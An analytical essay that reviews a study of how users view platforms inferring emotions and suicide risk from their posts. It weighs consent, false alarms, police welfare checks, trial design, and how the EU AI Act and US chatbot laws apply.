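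The second sample had almost the same average scores as the first, but there was a large difference within it. In healthcare, trans and non-binary participants were about 15 points less comfortable than men, after adjusting for other factors. P8 had become more open to interventions when thinking of queer youth in a crisis. The finding comes from 44 adults in a different setting, but it is a reason to ask young queer people whether they would welcome the help, rather than assume it.

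A platform could test fit to context by asking different groups of users about each intervention, but this would cover only what users see. The platform could limit its messages to emergencies, as participant P8 wanted, and still infer everyone's emotions to find those emergencies. It could also use the same inferences to sell advertising. A proper test would also have to track which parts of the company receive an inference, what they do with it and how long they keep it.

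### What could replace a guaranteed benefit

P7 said that if an intervention worked and they felt better, "I can't be upset about it". P10 would accept support that had some form of certification, or had gone through a process of "guaranteeing that it's not shitty so I feel worse". Roemmich and Andalibi list guaranteed positive outcomes as a requirement for a trustworthy system, but admit that a guarantee might be hard to deliver.

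No platform could honestly promise that a message will help a particular person. It has to decide whether to send the message before P7 can judge the result, and a message that comforts one person may irritate another. Even doctors and therapists cannot promise that a treatment will help a particular patient. But a platform can find out whether people who receive a message do better on average than similar people who don't.

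Simply asking people how they feel before and after the platform responds would be misleading, because people often post about distress at their lowest point, and many would feel better a few days later whatever the platform did. A randomized trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning flagged users to different responses and comparing what happens to them. Clicks on a helpline number are also a poor measure, since someone may click and not call, or call and get no help.

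Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 1 percent of flagged users would otherwise harm themselves in the following month, and that a message would reduce that share by a fifth. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A large platform has enough users, but finding out who had harmed themselves would require health records or follow-up surveys, which would raise further privacy problems.

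The ethical obstacles are greater. Withholding help from people in danger would be hard to defend, although a platform could compare two kinds of message or introduce a new one in some regions first. Consent is another difficulty. Roemmich and Andalibi recall the backlash against Facebook's 2014 study of whether emotions spread between users, when people objected to being studied without their consent.

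P10's idea of certification sets a more achievable standard, because P10 mainly wanted assurance that the support would not make things worse. An outside body could set a limit on how often an intervention leaves people feeling worse, test the system against it, and withdraw approval if it failed. The test would have to measure the message's effect on people the software had flagged by mistake, because a review of the wording alone would miss any harm to them. In the earlier example, people flagged by mistake make up 99 percent of those flagged. If a message upset just 5 percent of them, it would upset about 500 people to reach 90 who were in danger.

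### Asking people with suicidal thoughts

The people these systems are meant to help may see outreach differently from the Michigan participants, who were mostly unreceptive to it. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*, asked users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, about private messages offering help. They first held two group interviews with 17 people who had had suicidal thoughts. Participants were wary of messages from strangers and wanted to know whether the sender was a marketing account. They asked for a short message, a clearer account name and the phone numbers of crisis centres.

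For the larger survey, the researchers collected 65,352 comments under the last post of a well-known blogger who had died by suicide. Six psychology students rated the comments for risk, and the team invited the 4,222 users whose comments suggested suicidal thoughts. Of the 725 who replied, 51 percent had attempted suicide, and 79 percent were not opposed to online suicide intervention.

That is much more favourable than the 2021 interviews, and it comes from people with far more experience of the problem. But only 17 percent of those invited replied, and people who resent unexpected messages about suicide were probably less likely to answer one. If everyone who didn't reply was opposed, the share not opposed would fall to 14 percent. Respondents were also mostly young women, and not being opposed to the help doesn't mean they wanted it.

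The offer also differed from the one in the Michigan interviews because it came from a research group and respondents could judge specific wording. They cared about who was writing, and 37 percent wanted the sender to explain its identity before expressing concern, while fewer wanted the reverse. Only 17 percent preferred an introduction saying that a system had found them through a keyword search, although others did not mind how they had been found. More than half wanted practical suggestions for coping with a crisis, which a platform could offer without claiming to care.

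Tan and colleagues measured whether people would accept a message, not whether it would keep them safe. During the study, they immediately offered emergency help to anyone whose comment the students had placed in the highest risk category. They do not report how many of those people replied or what happened to them.

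## What the authors concluded about consent, policing and regulation

Participants also wanted a say in whether a platform could intervene at all. P2 thought intervention would be "a good thing" unless it was forced on people, at which point "things have gone too far". P8 wanted "bounds" on help even for people in an acute crisis. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude from such remarks that participants wanted platforms to be open about what they do, obtain meaningful consent, let people control whether they take part, and submit to outside regulation.

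The evidence is stronger for consent than for regulation. The passage on control quotes only P2 and P8, and neither mentions a regulator. P8 did not say who should set the bounds. P10's wish for certification comes closer to supporting regulation, since someone other than the platform would probably have to do the certifying.

P2's condition is also easier to meet than the paper suggests. Roemmich and Andalibi read it as opposition to any intervention without consent, but showing users a helpline number they can ignore forces nothing on them, even if software read their posts without permission. Users can't ignore a police visit in the same way, and someone might let a platform read their posts and show them a message but never agree to let it tell anyone else.

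### Consent by using the site

Facebook scanned all posts for suicide risk and did not let users opt out. When a journalist asked about this, a representative replied that "by using Facebook, you are opting into" the scanning of posts, comments and videos. Roemmich and Andalibi trace this answer to notice and choice, the approach to privacy long used by the US Federal Trade Commission, in which a company discloses its data practices and the user accepts them or leaves.

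Roemmich and Andalibi argue that users face a false choice between accepting emotion recognition and leaving the platform. Privacy notices are hard to understand and favour the company. People who leave lose contact with friends and access to information, and marginalised people who rely on online communities for support lose the most. If they are right, some of the people most likely to need help are also the least able to refuse the scanning.

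This is a convincing answer to Facebook's claim that its users have consented, but it does not show that the scanning is wrong. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because they assume most people would want to be saved, and Facebook could have defended its program the same way. The authors could reply that a doctor can see the patient is unconscious, while Facebook reads everyone's posts to find out who might be in trouble.

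In schools, someone other than the student consents to monitoring. GoGuardian's software for monitoring students' devices covered Chromebooks in more than ten thousand North American schools in 2021. Its Beacon module, offered to existing customers at no extra cost, checks web searches, social media, chats, forums, email and online collaboration tools for signs of suicide or violence. GoGuardian relied on schools to consent under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Roemmich and Andalibi object that children and parents had little or no way to opt out.

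That law protects only children under 13, so it does not require anyone's consent for most high-school students. Students who need the laptop for homework cannot stop using it, so they have even less real choice than Facebook users. But a school is responsible for its students and employs people who know them, so it has a better claim than a social media company to step in when a child is in danger.

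### Scanning everyone to find a few

Software has to scan most or all posts to find the few people in danger, so a clearer notice would not remove the conflict between privacy and preventing harm. Roemmich and Andalibi argue that this scanning violates contextual integrity because it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared their posts, much as a doctor would by telling a patient's employer about the patient's health.

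Scanning alone may not break those norms, since platforms also scan posts for spam and few people mind. The bigger change is that the platform turns a sentence written for friends into an estimate of suicide risk, which may go to a company reviewer and then to the police. Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed the theory, accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one. Friends read each other's posts partly to notice when someone is struggling, so a defender of scanning could argue that it serves the same purpose. That defence is strongest when the scan leads to a prompt to call a friend, and weakest if the company also uses the estimate to choose advertisements.

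One alternative is to scan only the posts of people who sign up. In the British survey by Ford and colleagues, 41 percent of respondents with a history of depression said they would consent to having their posts analysed. If the same share of people in imminent danger enrolled, the software in the earlier made-up example would flag about 37 of the 100 people in danger instead of 90. Real enrolment would probably be lower, because saying yes in a survey is easier than changing a setting, and someone planning suicide may not want anyone to stop them.

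An opt-in system would not make the alarms more reliable, because false alarms would fall by roughly the same proportion as true ones. But the people who risked a false alarm would have agreed to that risk.

Roemmich and Andalibi are right that a platform cannot both scan everyone and let each person decide whether to be scanned. They do not discuss how many missed emergencies would be acceptable in exchange for that control. Judging that seems to require knowing how often the software is wrong and whether the interventions work.

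Asking for separate permissions would reduce the conflict. A platform could show a helpline number by default, keep no record of doing so, and let users turn the feature off. It could also ask users in advance whom to contact in an emergency, so that someone who had previously been suicidal could name a sister and rule out the police. The platform would still have to decide what to do for users who named nobody.

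### When the platform calls the police

The authors warn most seriously about welfare checks. People with mental illness, they write, face involuntary care more than any other group, and hospitals are more likely to admit members of racial and ethnic minorities against their will. Police encounters with people in a mental health crisis often end in violence, and police violence already disproportionately affects Black, Brown and Indigenous people in the US. A false positive exposes someone who was never in crisis to these risks.

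This argument relies on other research. None of the participants quoted in the paper talks about a police visit, although P6 feared an investigation over a misread post. Roemmich and Andalibi also have no figures on how often Facebook's referrals led to a rescue, an injury or an involuntary admission. They call for research with people who have been through such a referral.

Because few users are at risk of suicide, even good software can produce mostly false alarms, and police could make many needless visits. Better accuracy would not remove the problem, because a Black user who is suicidal may be in as much danger from armed officers as one who is not. The danger may even be greater, since officers may mistake distress for a threat. The objection is therefore mainly to sending police, and it also applies when a worried friend calls them. A platform could address much of it by contacting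 a crisis team that works without police, where one exists. Software still makes the problem larger because it can flag people whom no friend would have reported.

Failing to call anyone can also cost lives, so a defender of welfare checks could argue that they save more people than they hurt. Even if that is true on average, it may not be true for every group. For example, checks could help white users and harm Black users, which a single total for all users would not show.

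Roemmich and Andalibi also worry about uses unrelated to wellbeing. Researchers have estimated the risk of violence from social media posts, and the US government has shown interest in using such work. The authors fear that this could discourage people from joining civil rights protests, and they urge companies to screen what they share with third parties. Suicide-prevention systems don't have to lead to such uses, but they would make them easier because the company would already be inferring danger from posts.

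### Academic partners and company publicity

Several participants were more comfortable with academic research, so the authors warn that platforms could use university partners to win unearned trust. They draw on Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, who pointed out that technology companies fund computer science departments, employ professors and publish papers with them. Hanna and Whittaker's main example was Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models.

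The warning is reasonable, although the interviews did not ask about partnerships. P3 trusted a hypothetical newcomer whose app was based on research, which is quite different from Facebook adding a university's name to its app. Yet if academics refused such partnerships, only the companies would judge their own systems. A partnership would deserve more trust if the researchers had their own funding and could publish error rates without the company's approval.

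The authors' suspicion of companies also shapes how they explain the favourable answers. They find it somewhat contradictory that people accepted for others what they disliked for themselves. They suggest that publicity from companies such as Facebook and GoGuardian, and hopeful talk about AI from the press and government, have made people more willing to accept surveillance.

Roemmich and Andalibi call this speculation. They did not test it in the interviews, and they do not report asking participants whether they had seen any such publicity. People can also consistently refuse help they don't need while wanting it for someone who might die. And if publicity can explain approval, bad publicity can explain disapproval, since Facebook's scandals were widely reported before the interviews. Researchers could test the idea by showing one group a company's description of its system, another group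 a critic's, and a third group neither, then comparing their answers.

### What thirteen refusals can justify

Roemmich and Andalibi write that they do not aim to make normative statements about whether these interventions should exist. Yet they later make plainly normative statements, writing that people "should not be subject to" such an opaque and invasive technology, and that if people neither want nor need it, responsible design "must listen". They could reply that they object to how companies impose the technology now, and leave open whether an acceptable version could exist. Their conclusion mostly fits that reading, since it lists conditions that companies would have to meet.

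A larger problem is that the participants were not united enough to support this argument. The authors describe the participants' rejection as "overall consistent and clear", but P2 thought unforced help would be good and P12 wanted health information for herself. For support, the authors cite a Gartner survey of 4,000 people in the US and UK, in which more than 52 percent did not want software to analyse their faces for emotion. This is a narrow majority, and the result applies only to facial analysis.

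Still, the sample size matters less if the argument is about rights. If everyone is entitled to refuse this kind of attention from a company, a system with no opt-out wrongs anyone who refuses, even if only one person does. That is a reason to let people opt out, but not to take the system away from people who want it. Thirteen mostly well-educated adults cannot refuse on behalf of someone in danger, and most of the Weibo users with suicidal thoughts who answered Tan and colleagues were not opposed to online intervention.

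The authors have a good reply to this too, because they warn against treating data subjects as "others" and assuming what would be good for them. A company that scans everyone on behalf of people at risk may be doing that, and it could ask those people first. The authors could add that a company that wants to read everyone's posts to protect a small fraction of users should have to show that doing so works.

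### What European law covers

The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which regulates emotion recognition directly but largely leaves out the kind of system the study examined. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) therefore exclude software that infers emotions from the content of written text. This means the definition does not cover Facebook's scoring of posts, though it would cover software that inferred the same user's mood from their typing rhythm.

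Others use the term "emotion recognition" more broadly. Roemmich and Andalibi include text analysis among its methods, as does *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the American privacy group EPIC.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, where people have little power to refuse. It makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but under the European Commission's guidelines these cover only therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and the protection of life and health. Employers and schools may not use data collected under either exception for anything else. General monitoring of wellbeing does not qualify, even if it is presented as support, and the guidelines specifically rule out systems for detecting depression or burnout.

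It is less clear whether the ban covers software that detects suicidal intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions. The Commission's guidelines treat intentions as included, but they are not binding. A school could also argue that suicide prevention falls under the safety exception, though it would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work.

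The table shows how the Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to several systems:

| System | Banned? | Other emotion recognition rules |
|---|---|---|
| Platform scores the text of posts for suicide risk | No | None |
| Platform infers emotions from faces or voices in live video | No | Must tell users; high-risk duties to follow |
| School searches students' messages for signs of distress | No | None |
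| School uses cameras to detect depression | Yes | Not applicable |

The third row describes Beacon's method. The ban stops a European school from watching students' faces for signs of depression, but not from searching their emails for the same signs. Other laws may still prevent that. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so data protection law can restrict emotion inference without a special rule on biometrics. The same reasoning might extend to text.

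Outside work and education, the Act classes biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements such as human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. But since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission. This requirement mostly gives social media users notice rather than a choice.

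### American law and today's alerts

In 2021 Roemmich and Andalibi wrote that US laws protecting medical and mental health data did not cover what companies inferred from people's online activity. Washington State's My Health My Data Act narrowed that gap in 2023 by covering health information that companies infer from other data. The act probably covers a suicide-risk score, but it may not cover a guess that someone felt sad after a break-up.

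Newer chatbot laws require companies to look for suicidal users. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires companion chatbots to refer users who express such thoughts. Neither law requires companies to call the police or to infer feelings that users have not expressed to the chatbot. But a company could not comply by checking only the users who had opted in.

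From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. Like Meta's count of emergency referrals, that number will not show how many referrals were needed or whether they helped.

Companies differ in whom they alert. Meta alerts emergency services and parents. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. The next month, it introduced parental alerts for ChatGPT. If its software detects that a teenager may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case and can notify the parents.

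An alert to parents avoids the dangers of a police visit, and many parents would be desperate to receive one. But alerting parents works only if they are safe to tell. For a teenager hiding their sexuality from hostile parents, an alert could start the conversation they fear.
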